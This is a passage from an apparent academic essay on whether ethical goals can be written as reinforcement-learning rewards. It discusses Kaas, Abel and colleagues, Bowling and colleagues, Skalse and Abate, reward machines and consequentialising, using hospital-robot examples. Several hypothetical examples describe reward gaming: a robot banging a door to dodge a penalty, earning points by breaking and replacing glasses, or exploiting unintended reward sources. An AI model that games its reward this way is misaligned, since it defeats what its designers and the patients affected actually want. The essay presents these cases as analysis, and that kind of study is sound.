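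Kaas defines rigidity as "an inability to act in situations that were not explicitly accounted for", and describes reinforcement learning as using "evaluative feedback" to cultivate the behaviour that people want. Kaas counts a machine as ethical if its behaviour fits what people consider ethically desirable or acceptable, or if it can reason about ethics. Together, these definitions suggest that human approval can set the standard and feedback can train the machine to meet it, without anyone having to define ethical terms.

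One of his examples is a robot that looks after children or old people and causes harm by recharging its battery at the wrong moment. Nobody could list all such moments in advance. But if the robot lost reward whenever it was charging while someone needed it, it might learn to charge at quieter times.

Learning from reward avoids rigidity, at least as Kaas defines it, because a learned policy selects some action in every state it can represent, though that action may not be a good one. A rule-based robot could also avoid rigidity with a final rule to stop and call a nurse whenever no other rule applies, and that design might be safer in an unfamiliar situation.

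Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, had made a similar complaint about particular systems. In one of these, by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, a robot checks an instruction against logical conditions before it obeys. One of the rules is

$$\bigl(\mathrm{obl}(\alpha,\varphi) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi)\bigr) \rightarrow \mathrm{goal}(\alpha,\varphi),$$

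which makes agent $\alpha$ adopt the goal $\varphi$ if it has an obligation to achieve $\varphi$ and no permission to leave it undone. The rule is perfectly exact, but the ethics is all in the facts about obligations and permissions, and the robot cannot reason about any that its programmers left out. MedEthEx, a program that advises on medical decisions, learns from example dilemmas which duties outweigh which. It still needs a list of duties in advance, and somebody has to put each dilemma into a suitable form.

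Abel, MacGlashan and Littman proposed an agent that treats the true ethical utility function, a rule that scores what happens by its ethical worth, as a hidden fact about the world. They tried the idea on two toy dilemmas. The agent gathers evidence about the function while it acts, so nobody has to supply specific norms beforehand. But Abel and colleagues acknowledge that a designer must still model the space of possible utility functions and how observations depend on them.

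A small calculation shows how much that requirement can matter. Suppose the designer of the hospital robot includes two candidates. Under $u_1$ only injuries are bad, and under $u_2$ injuries and waking patients are both bad. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each and updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(u_2 \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid u_2)\,P(u_2)}{P(o \mid u_1)\,P(u_1) + P(o \mid u_2)\,P(u_2)}.$$

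The robot wakes a patient, and a nurse complains. If the designer's model gives such a complaint a probability of 0.8 under $u_2$ and 0.1 under $u_1$ (nurses sometimes complain for no reason), the probability of $u_2$ rises to $0.4/0.45$, or about 0.89. Then the robot insults a patient, and the nurse complains again. Neither candidate counts insults as bad, so the model gives this complaint a probability of 0.1 under both, and the robot's estimates stay the same however many times this happens. The robot can learn which of the designer's definitions of harm is right, but it can't learn one that the designer left off the list. A richer set of candidates makes such an omission less likely and leaves the designer with less to define.

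### What a grader can leave undefined

Kaas's claim is most plausible when a person gives the scores directly. Teachers grade essays without a theory of good writing, and pupils learn from the grades. Reinforcement learning needs a number at each step, and the algorithm works the same way wherever that number comes from. A nurse who scores the robot's conduct judges particular cases and can leave the concept undefined.

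Kaas has since taken the idea further. In a 2025 chapter listed on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, he suggests training machines to imitate simulated moral exemplars. Exemplarist theories of ethics, the best known of which is Linda Zagzebski's, fix the meaning of moral terms by pointing to examples. A "good person" is a person like that one, much as "water" is stuff like the stuff in this glass. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, also proposes a virtue-based framework for artificial moral cognition.

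Someone still has to choose which people the system should learn from. Leben observes that a respected citizen of Aristotle's homeland would probably have owned slaves, and that many societies have raised people to approve of torture and genocide. Graders also tend to favour people they know and overlook effects on people far away. So a designer who uses human judgements as feedback has to make theoretical assumptions about which judgements are morally important. Making those assumptions is less work than defining harm, but it draws on much the same knowledge.

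Graders must also be exact about how much worse one harm is than another, which rule-writers can often leave vague. Someone can write the rule "do no harm" without deciding how much worse a broken wrist is than an insult, but a grader who scores both sets that difference, even without thinking about it. If a nurse deducts 3 points for an insult on Monday and 8 for the same insult on Friday, the robot will learn something like the average, which may or may not outweigh the reward for a faster delivery.

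Knoks and Slavkovik draw a related distinction between moral concepts that come in degrees, such as good and bad, and those that do not, such as right and wrong. Since a reward also comes in degrees, they conclude that one can't interpret it as a verdict of right or wrong. A designer who deducts 5 points for each wrong act has replaced a yes-or-no concept with a quantity. Carnap admired replacements like this in science, where temperature replaced "warm" for many purposes. In ethics, Strawson's objection applies to the replacement, because someone who asks whether it is wrong to lie to patients is not asking how many points to deduct for a lie.

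The grader's judgement also reaches the robot only through what the robot can detect. Suppose the robot can greet patients as it passes. Most enjoy this, but 30% are dozing and find it upsetting. A nurse who can see the difference gives 2 points for a welcome greeting and deducts 10 for an unwelcome one. If the robot's sensors can't distinguish the two groups, the expected reward for a greeting is

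$$0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times (-10) = -1.6,$$

so the robot learns to pass everyone in silence. The nurse's scores were right every time. The engineers who chose the sensors had merged two situations that the nurse keeps apart, and no amount of careful grading can separate them again.

Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on labelled examples to classify acts as permissible or not. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman report that its representation of dilemmas was specific to the ones it was built for, and that it was very sensitive to the mix of training examples. If one actor appeared more often than another, the network could learn different ethical rules for each.

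### What a formula already defines

A nurse can't score each of the millions of steps that a robot's training may take, so designers often write a formula to do it. To deduct points whenever the robot wakes a patient, they have to decide what counts as waking. They might count movement that a sensor registers in the bed within 30 seconds of the robot passing it.

This is an explication, so Carnap's criteria apply to it. It is exact and simple, but only moderately similar to the everyday concept, because it misses patients who lie awake without moving and includes patients who turn over in their sleep. Carnap asked for agreement in most of the cases people had already met. That is reasonable for a scientist but may be too little for a reward, because a learning algorithm searches for high-scoring behaviour and can find cases nobody had met. For example, a robot could avoid the penalty by banging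 the ward door and then waiting for the patient to settle before passing the bed.

Formulas also run into Dancy's argument. A common form is a weighted sum of features,

$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + w_2\phi_2(s,a) + \dots + w_n\phi_n(s,a),$$

where each $\phi_i$ measures one feature of the situation or action and each weight $w_i$ is fixed. If the robot earns a reward for handing a dropped walking stick back to a patient, it earns the same reward when the patient had taken the stick from the next bed. The designer can add a feature for who owns the stick, then another for the owner having lent it, and so on. McKeever and Ridge's writer of principles has the same list of exceptions to complete.

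In the 2021 slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis asks how to classify a machine of this kind, which learns its solution from a reward function that someone designed top-down. A sensible answer is to classify the two parts separately, since the designer supplies the definition and the machine learns the behaviour. Kaas's claim about rigidity may then be true of the behaviour, but the explication problem remains in the reward.

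Dennis also gives an example that lets us compare the two approaches using the same numbers. A smart home assigns $-1$ to having the lights on, $-1$ to people leaving the house and 10 to people being safe. It follows the traditional doctrine of double effect, which Dennis states as requiring that the balance of consequences be positive and that the agent not intend any of the bad ones. A fire starts at night, when people can find their way out only with the lights on. Evacuating them would use having the lights on and leaving the house, which both have negative values, as means to safety. The principle forbids this, so the house doesn't evacuate them.

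A machine that maximised the sum of these numbers would get $-1 - 1 + 10 = 8$ for evacuating and 0 for leaving people in the fire, so it would evacuate them. That is the right result, but the machine reaches it by ignoring the difference between intended and unintended harm, which many people think is morally important. In both designs, someone gave people leaving the house a negative value, perhaps with ordinary evenings in mind, and didn't consider fires. A test would reveal this mistake in the rule-based house because the result is absurd, but in the reward-maximising house it stays hidden until something makes the penalty for leaving large enough to change the machine's decision.

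### How far are the two problems the same?

| | Explication problem | Reward problem |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must make exact | The meaning of terms such as "harm" and the rules that use them | The number for each step, including its size relative to all the others |
| Who does it | Ethicists, lawyers and programmers, before the machine runs | Engineers who write a formula, or people who score the machine's conduct |
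| Cases or concepts | Concepts, which people test against cases | Concepts in a formula, cases in human scores |
| How errors show | A rule gives an absurd answer or none | The machine earns a high return and behaves badly |
| How to repair them | Rewrite the definition or add an exception | Change the formula, features or scores, and train again |

The last two rows favour rules, other things being equal. People can read a rule and object to it before the machine runs, and Dennis notes that in theory the people affected could approve the whole ethical encoding. They could also read a reward formula, but they would have to work out what behaviour it leads to. The medicine robot example showed that this behaviour can depend on the length of a corridor.

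Doing without definitions also makes a machine's decisions harder to explain. Knoks and Slavkovik object that a machine trained on human feedback can justify a decision only by the fact that it maximised the reward. Hutler and colleagues think a physiotherapy robot should be able to explain an action by mentioning the harm to the patient that it was avoiding. A hospital that requires such explanations will need some account of what harm is, even if the robot learned to avoid harm without one.

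A designer who writes the reward as a formula faces largely the same problem as a rule-writer. Both must choose exact substitutes for ethical concepts, and the designer must also set their weights. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) presumably have this partly in mind when they list "inadequate reward functions to represent complex ethical norms" among the difficulties of reinforcement learning. Kaas's claim that the method escapes the problems of top-down approaches is hard to defend for rewards written this way.

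Kaas's position is much stronger when the reward comes directly from human scores. Nobody has to define harm, and a grader can respond to an odd case that no rule-writer foresaw. Someone must still choose the graders, keep their scores consistent and give the machine sensors that can detect the differences they respond to. These tasks are difficult, but a hospital could make progress on them without settling any dispute in moral philosophy.

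A learned reward, where a model trained on human scores predicts the score for new cases, only partly avoids the need to define ethical terms. No person writes a definition, but the model has to separate harmful acts from harmless ones in cases that no grader has seen, and the boundary it learns serves as a definition. The designer can't read that boundary and can only check it against more human judgements. These checks work well enough while the graders agree. But if half of them deduct 6 points for a comforting lie to a patient and the other half award 4, a model trained to predict the average will deduct 1, which matches nobody's view. More scores won't resolve that disagreement. The graders would have to discuss what is wrong with lying to patients and whether it applies to this lie.

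## Can every ethical goal be written as a reward?

Even after the graders have had their discussion and the hospital knows exactly how it wants the robot to behave, there may be no reward function that leads to that behaviour. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004, however, that a suitable reward always exists. According to his reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

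If the hospital wants the robot to follow one policy, which fixes an action for every state, a designer can write that goal as a reward by giving 1 point whenever the robot takes that action and 0 otherwise. The policy then has the highest return from every state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call this version "rather trivial". The designer must already know the right action in every state, which leaves the robot nothing to work out. The question is harder when the goal compares many policies. Ethical goals usually do, because several ways of behaving are acceptable and some failures are worse than others.

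### What a goal must be like for a reward to exist

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Michael Bowling and colleagues, treats a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is everything an agent has observed and done up to some point. Because chance plays a part, the preference also covers lotteries, such as a 10% chance of one history and a 90% chance of another. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the hospital always prefers the lottery it produces. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists for exactly those goals that satisfy five conditions:

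- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the hospital prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who thinks that justice and mercy can't be compared may have no answer.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third possibility, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A hospital that would not accept the slightest risk of a death to make deliveries punctual rejects this.
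- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two possible futures may weaken the preference between them, by a factor that depends on the step, but cannot reverse it.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They guarantee a utility function $u$ that scores whole histories and whose expected value matches the hospital's preferences. A reward of a sort then exists automatically. For a step $t$ after a history $h$, it is the change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. But this reward can depend on everything that has happened since the robot was switched on. The fifth condition removes that dependence, because it allows the designer to write

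$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$. The reward $r(t)$ now depends on a single step. The discount $\gamma(t)$ may vary from step to step, which gives the designer more freedom than the usual fixed discount factor. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

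All five conditions can fail for goals that a sensible person might hold. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to independence on grounds of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to the only dose of a drug, a hospital may be indifferent about who gets it and still prefer tossing a coin to giving it to one of them outright. Independence rules this out because it requires a coin toss between two equally good outcomes to be as good as either outcome.

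Transitivity can fail when a goal pools several people's views. Suppose three nurses rank an honest answer, a tactful silence and a comforting lie. The first prefers them in that order, the second prefers silence, then the lie, then honesty, and the third prefers the lie, then honesty, then silence. Two of the three prefer honesty to silence, two prefer silence to the lie, and two prefer the lie to honesty. A designer could write a reward that fits any one nurse's ranking, but *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a cycle with the same two-thirds majorities to show that no single reward can fit pooled judgements of this kind.

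### Two promises that a reward cannot balance

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences about histories. Earlier work by Abel and colleagues started from behaviour and defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories (courses of events). A ranking of trajectories can include fallback goals, such as reaching an intermediate point within 20 steps if the agent does not reach the goal safely within 30. All three kinds of task include some that no Markov reward can express.

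A small case is enough to show why. Suppose the robot has promised a spare blanket to each of two patients. It decides at the first bed whether to keep its promise, then decides again at the second, and its state records only which bed it has reached. Let $x_K$ and $x_B$ be the rewards for keeping and breaking the first promise, and $y_K$ and $y_B$ those for the second, after any discounting. The four policies have these returns:

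$$\begin{aligned} V(\text{both}) &= x_K + y_K, & V(\text{first only}) &= x_K + y_B,\\ V(\text{second only}) &= x_B + y_K, & V(\text{neither}) &= x_B + y_B. \end{aligned}$$

Adding them in pairs gives

$$V(\text{both}) + V(\text{neither}) = V(\text{first only}) + V(\text{second only}),$$

since each side contains all four rewards once.

Now suppose the hospital thinks the robot does equally well if it keeps both promises, only the first or only the second. These three policies must tie for the highest return, $v$. The equation becomes $v + V(\text{neither}) = 2v$, so $V(\text{neither})$ is also $v$. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good therefore makes breaking both promises just as good. If the hospital gives up the tie, it can use a reward of 1 for each promise kept. The returns are then 2, 1, 1 and 0, so every acceptable policy still ranks above the unacceptable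 one.

A slightly different goal can't be written as a reward even if we give up the tie. Suppose that only two blankets are left and the ward must hold one in reserve, so the robot should keep exactly one promise. Both acceptable policies must then have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. This would make the right side of the equation greater than the left, which is impossible because the two sides are equal. Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this case in their proof, and show that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't help. The goal also violates Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition. The robot should break the second promise if it kept the first, and keep the second if it broke the first, so an earlier step reverses a later preference.

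A practical designer might simply pick one patient to favor. With a reward of 1 for keeping the first promise and −1 for keeping the second, the robot gives the first patient a blanket and holds the other blanket in reserve, which is acceptable. But if the first patient is away having an X-ray and the robot can't deliver the blanket, keeping the second promise still earns −1, so the robot breaks both promises even though both blankets are available.

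Other ethical goals have the same structure. Abel and colleagues mention an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Similarly, a hospital may not mind whether its robot addresses patients formally or informally, as long as it treats them all alike. If a reward makes "always formal" and "always informal" both optimal, it also makes every mixture of the two optimal.

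The obstacle disappears if the robot's state at the second bed also records what it did at the first. The designer can then give 1 point at the second bed if the robot has kept exactly one promise and 0 otherwise. The two acceptable policies have a return of 1, and the others have a return of 0. The robot also copes when the patient is away for an X-ray.

This memory can greatly increase the number of states. With 20 promises, a robot that remembers every earlier choice could reach the last bed in any of $2^{19}$ states, or about half a million, and a learner that uses a table has to try out its actions in each of them. If only the number of kept promises matters, 20 states are enough. But the designer has to know in advance which facts about the past are morally important, and the robot has to be able to detect them.

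Abel and colleagues' second type of counterexample is less worrying. If two policies differ only in a state that the robot never reaches, no reward can give them different returns from the starting state. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce the same histories, so on their account nobody has a reason to prefer one. Someone who cares about a robot's character might disagree if one policy would steal from a pharmacy the robot never visits and the other wouldn't.

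### A test for whether a reward exists

A designer doesn't have to find such contradictions by hand. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes a task and a fully described environment, and either returns a suitable reward or correctly reports that there is none. It relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards,

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{s,a} \rho^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

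where $\rho^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. The environment and the policy determine these weights, so only the rewards are unknown. Each demand that one policy beat another is then a linear inequality, and standard software for linear programming can solve thousands of those together. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm needs to compare them only with unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state.

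The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of its input. But the input includes the task, which can be enormous. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies. With 20 states instead of four, it has about 3.5 billion, too many for anyone to write out a full ranking. The polynomial running time also depends on allowing any number as a reward. If rewards must be 0 or 1, deciding whether a suitable reward exists for a ranking is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves every case efficiently.

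Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how often a suitable reward exists in small random environments, usually with four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. A suitable reward existed more often when the acceptable policies only had to beat the others than when they all had to tie for best. Suitable rewards became rarer as the sets grew larger and as the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

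These results show that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to contrived examples, but they don't show how many ethical goals are inexpressible. Unlike a random collection of policies, the policies a hospital would accept usually have something in common, such as waking nobody, and a reward can often express it.

A second experiment tested whether an agent could learn from a reward the algorithm had designed. The environment was the textbook grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The set of acceptable policies contained two very cautious ones. Next to the fire, both chose a safe sideways move and relied on slipping to make progress.

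Over 50 runs of 250 episodes each, Q-learning with the designed reward quickly learned one of the two. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

### Several goals, risk and the ability to turn back

Skalse and Abate ask which tasks in three broad classes a Markov reward can express. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training often doesn't reach the best one.

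Their first class has several objectives, such as the welfare of several patients. They prove that if any single reward reproduces the desired ranking, then a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. That excludes many ways in which people think about fairness and duty:

| Rule for ranking policies | An ethical reading |
|---|---|
| Compare the first objective, and use the second only to break ties | Safety comes before efficiency, whatever the gain |
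| Compare the worst result on any objective | The worst-off patient matters most |
| Count the objectives that reach a threshold | As many patients as possible should get adequate care |
| Maximise one objective once another reaches a threshold | Work fast, provided that care is good enough |

No weighted sum of patients' benefits can reproduce a rule that prefers whichever policy gives the worst-off patient the most. Suppose that one policy gives two patients benefits of 10 and 0, another gives them 0 and 10, and a third gives them 4 each. The rule prefers the third. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the first two policies score $5(w_1 + w_2)$ on average, and the third scores $4(w_1 + w_2)$. If the weights add up to more than zero, at least one of the first two beats the third. If they don't, the third scores no better than a policy that gives neither patient any benefit, although the rule prefers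 the third to that policy too.

Having many goals does not by itself cause this trouble. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number, and that if the weights depend on context, a designer can include the context in the state. Strict priority is also less of a problem than the theorem suggests. In a known ward with finitely many deterministic policies, a large enough weight on safety ranks them all correctly. No weight is large enough once the ranking includes policies that choose at random, because these can make the sacrifice of safety arbitrarily small. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) show that without continuity, a list of rewards compared in order of priority replaces the single reward. The agent's optimal policies then keep many of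 the convenient properties they have under a single reward.

The second class involves risk. Suppose one delivery schedule wakes a patient on exactly two nights out of ten. Another has a 15% chance of waking the patient on all ten nights and otherwise wakes them on none. With a penalty of $p$ per waking and no discounting, the expected penalties are $2p$ and $1.5p$, so the robot chooses the gamble however large $p$ is. A hospital may well prefer two bad nights to a risk of ten, because each further night without sleep does more harm than the last.

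To express that, the designer needs a penalty that grows faster than the total number of wakings. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can do this in general. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns differ only by a constant and a change of scale. A suitable reward may still exist in a particular environment, but designing it takes detailed knowledge of that environment. Memory helps again, since the robot's state can include the number of bad nights so far. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) report similar recent work by Ávila Pires and others, in which an agent can aim to keep a running total within a given range.

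The third class, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concerns what an agent could do and not only what it does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. The agent need not go back, but it must never make going back impossible. Many ethical requirements have this form. For example, a care robot should never block a nurse's only route to a patient, even if no nurse needs to come that day.

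For any one building, a designer can write a reward for this by listing the positions that would block access. But no reward works in all buildings, because a position that blocks access in one room may be harmless in a room with a second door. The robot's state and action are the same in both rooms, so an ordinary reward has the same value in both. Skalse and Abate think that having to make the list defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unmapped environments. They also point out that researchers have built special algorithms for some tasks in all three classes, so a task without a Markov reward may still be learnable.

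### Duties that depend on the past

Some duties exist only because of something the agent did earlier. If a robot breaks a patient's glasses, it ought to get them replaced, but it may have no such duty if the patient sat on them, even though the broken glasses look the same. Logicians call a duty that arises from breaking another duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. In an example from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet isn't full, it ought to place an order next.

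These duties have troubled logicians because they need more than a division between ideal and non-ideal situations. As *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains, a world in which someone makes amends is still imperfect, but it is better than one in which nobody does. Rewards can easily express such degrees. The designer might want a return of 0 if the robot breaks nothing, −2 if it breaks something and replaces it, and −10 if it breaks something and doesn't replace it. The designer can get this by deducting 10 points for the breakage and giving 8 back for the replacement.

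But if the 8 points are available for any replacement, the robot can earn them all day by replacing glasses that nobody has broken. The reward has to depend on whether the robot owes anything, and that is a fact about its history. A reward machine adds just that much memory. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. A designer specifies a finite set of machine states, a list of events that the robot can detect, and the reward for each move between machine states. For this example, two machine states are enough:

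| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owes nothing | Robot breaks something | Owes a replacement | −10 |
| Owes nothing | Robot replaces something | Owes nothing | 0 |
| Owes a replacement | Robot replaces it | Owes nothing | 8 |
| Owes a replacement | Robot breaks something else | Owes a replacement | −10 |

The robot then learns a policy over pairs of states, one of the ward and one of the machine. *RM-VLM* (2026) states in its formal definition that a reward that depends on history in the original states becomes Markov in these pairs, so the usual algorithms apply. In this example, the number of states only doubles. The sizes of the rewards still matter. If the designer gave 12 points for a replacement, the robot could gain 2 points every time it broke something and replaced it.

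The last row of the table shows that if the robot breaks two things and replaces one, the machine treats it as owing nothing. A designer can add a machine state for two debts, another for three and so on, but a finite machine can't count without limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the finite machine with a specification language that has its own memory and can therefore count. Deadlines also add machine states. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems* (2024) includes a norm of paying a cleaner within the next 30 steps, and a machine needs about 30 states to track this deadline.

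Temporal logic offers a more compact way to state duties over time. It adds operators such as "always" ($\Box$) and "eventually" ($\Diamond$) to ordinary logic, and the agent tries to maximise the probability that a formula is true. The duty of restitution becomes

$$\Box\,(\text{break} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{replace}),$$

which means that whenever the robot breaks something, it later replaces something. The formula is much easier to read than a table of rewards. However, it is true both of a robot that never breaks anything and of one that breaks a pair of glasses every morning and replaces it every afternoon. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a formula is simply true or false of each trajectory, so it can't put three deterministic policies in strict order when chance plays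 no part. Restitution needs three levels, so one formula cannot express it fully.

"Eventually" also has no deadline. A robot that keeps putting off the replacement breaks the rule only if it never does it, so no finite record of its behaviour can prove a violation. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) examines such goals, with the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Suppose the designer uses the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. A car that visits once and then waits at home forever has the same average as one that never leaves home, so no Markov reward can make only the first optimal. A reward machine that counts visits solves this, and the paper proves that a similar translation into average rewards exists for every formula of linear temporal logic, the standard kind of temporal logic. No such translation into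 discounted rewards exists. With average rewards, though, an agent can learn the optimal policy only in the limit, with no guarantee of getting close to it within any fixed time.

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and found that reward machines, temporal logic and average rewards can each express some ranking of policies that the other two can't. A few very general methods could express nearly everything, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise those efficiently. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) keep duties as separate logical constraints instead of translating them into rewards.

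Reward machines and temporal logic do not solve the explication problem either. Someone must still define an event such as "robot breaks something" in terms of what the robot can detect, and decide whether a scratched lens counts as broken.

### No reward exists, or nobody can find it

The theorems concern goals that no reward can express, even when the designer knows everything about the goal and the environment. They usually don't support concluding from a robot's misbehavior that ethics can't be put into numbers. The robot that woke a patient on every tenth delivery had a penalty of 50 when it needed more than 60, so a suitable reward existed and its designer had missed it.

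Most of the impossibility results here also depend on how much the state contains. The goals involving exactly one promise, consistent treatment, restitution and the growing harm of lost sleep can all be written as rewards once the state includes the relevant history. A few goals can't be, even if the state includes the full history. Suppose a hospital wants the risk of a serious injury to be below 1 in 1,000 and doesn't care how far below. If nothing else differs, the expected return changes in proportion to the risk. A reward that makes risks of zero and 1 in 2,000 equally good therefore makes every risk equally good, however much of the history it takes into account. Subramani and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for goals that set a threshold on a probability. The hospital can reward lower risks instead, but that is a different goal, and it may lead the robot to give up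 useful work to reduce the risk further than the hospital requires.

A proof that a reward exists may still be of little use. To derive a history-dependent reward from a utility function, for example, the designer has to know how good every possible history is, which is the ethical knowledge the hospital was struggling to write down. Bowling and colleagues add that the agent and an outside observer with limited memory may both be unable to compute such a reward.

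Researchers are still working out which goals can be written as which kind of reward. Abel and Ho list 11 ways to represent goals and rate eight of them as more expressive than Markov reward. They also restate the 2021 theorem as if every finite environment had a task that Markov reward can't express. The original proof shows this only for some environments. It is false for a robot with a single choice between two actions, because a designer can reward either action or both equally.

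More testing and more human judgements can bring a designer closer to a good reward, but only if one exists for the states that the robot distinguishes. Skalse and Abate note that most methods for learning a reward from people assume that a single Markov reward fits their preferences. Nurses scoring the two promises would rate keeping the second one highly on some days and poorly on others, depending on what happened at the first bed. A reward model trained on those scores would learn an average, and the engineers might blame the nurses for being inconsistent.

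## Does maximising reward favour some moral theories over others?

The goals that were hardest to write as rewards involved promises, restitution and fairness. A utilitarian, who wants as much total welfare as possible, would have had less trouble, because a sum of rewards resembles a sum of welfare. So a designer who chooses reinforcement learning may also be favouring utilitarianism, perhaps without noticing.

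Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that maximising reward favours one theory, "a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism". Utilitarians in Jeremy Bentham's tradition need a non-moral sign of what is good, so they use pleasure and try to maximise it. A reinforcement learning agent treats reward in the same way. Roff concludes that several known failures of such agents match old objections to utilitarianism. Bentham held that pushpin, a simple game, is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. An agent that exploits an easy, unintended source of reward follows the same reasoning, since an instruction to maximise reward doesn't rule that source out.

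The comparison does show a shared structure, but "hedonistic" and "utilitarian" both overstate the similarity. Utilitarians count everyone's welfare equally, whereas an agent maximises whatever number its designer supplies. If a robot loses 1 point for each lie and nothing else affects its reward, it will learn to lie as rarely as possible, without regard to anyone's pleasure. Roff accepts that designing a reward is itself a moral choice, so a designer could choose differently.

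Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, is more cautious. He questions what he calls the simple thesis, that researchers can solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they like afterwards. He thinks reinforcement learning will probably be easier to align with theories that also maximise something over time under uncertainty, such as act utilitarianism, and finds it "less obvious" how to use the method for other theories. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) supports this view with examples of moral demands that designers may meet best through parts of the machine unrelated to its reward.

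### Can other theories be restated as maximising something?

Some philosophers would reply that nearly any moral theory can take this form. James Dreier described the method in 1993, and Douglas Portmore later developed it under the name "consequentialising". A philosopher using it counts everything that a theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right as part of the act's outcome, then ranks the outcomes so that the acts the theory calls right always have the highest-ranked ones. If the theory forbids lying, for example, any outcome in which I lie ranks below any in which I don't. The new theory tells me to bring about the best outcome, and it gives the same verdicts as the old one.

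Dreier saw that the ranking may have to differ from person to person. Many people think I shouldn't break a promise even to stop two other people from breaking theirs. But if everyone shared a ranking in which each broken promise was equally bad, I would have to break mine to prevent the other two. To avoid this, my ranking has to count the promises I break as worse than those other people break. A reward function can do this easily, because it belongs to one agent and can be written to penalise only what that agent does.

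It is harder to express as a reward the view that I shouldn't break a promise now even to stop myself from breaking two later. Suppose keeping a promise to one patient would drain a robot's battery and make it break promises to two others $k$ steps later. If every broken promise has a penalty of $p$, the penalty is $p$ for breaking the first promise and $2\gamma^{k}p$ for keeping it. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot breaks the first promise if the other two fall due within six steps ($2 \times 0.9^{6} \approx 1.06$) and keeps it if they fall due after seven or more ($2 \times 0.9^{7} \approx 0.96$). No theory of promising has such a cutoff. A designer could write a special reward for these conflicts, but would first have to know the right answer to each one.

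Consequentialising is generally of limited use to designers because it shows only that a suitable ranking exists, much as a reward exists for any single policy that someone has already written out. Critics also object that outcomes involving lies rank low because lying is wrong, so the ranking can't be what makes lying wrong. This objection matters less for a machine that people judge only by its behaviour.

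Campbell Brown argued in "Consequentialize This" (2011) that the method cannot work for some theories. He required a single ranking that covers every agent and every choice. This excludes theories that set different aims for different people, and theories on which the verdict between two options can depend on what else is available. It also excludes theories that allow real moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, because a ranking always puts some option at the top.

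An example from Joe Horton (2017) illustrates the last kind. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building, and you can save one or both, but either way you will lose your arms. Many people think you may do nothing, since the sacrifice is so great, but that it would be wrong to save one child when you could save both without losing anything more. If you could save only one, doing so would be admirable. A single ranking can't put saving one child below doing nothing when you could save both, and level with it when you could save only one.

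Most of Brown's limits are less serious for rewards than for rankings. Agents can have different rewards, and a robot's state can record which options it has, so a designer can reward the same rescue differently in Horton's two situations. Dilemmas are an exception, because among a finite number of actions, at least one always has the highest value. A reward can make even that action very bad, but it can't count every action as wrong.

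### Why is a prohibition hard to turn into a number?

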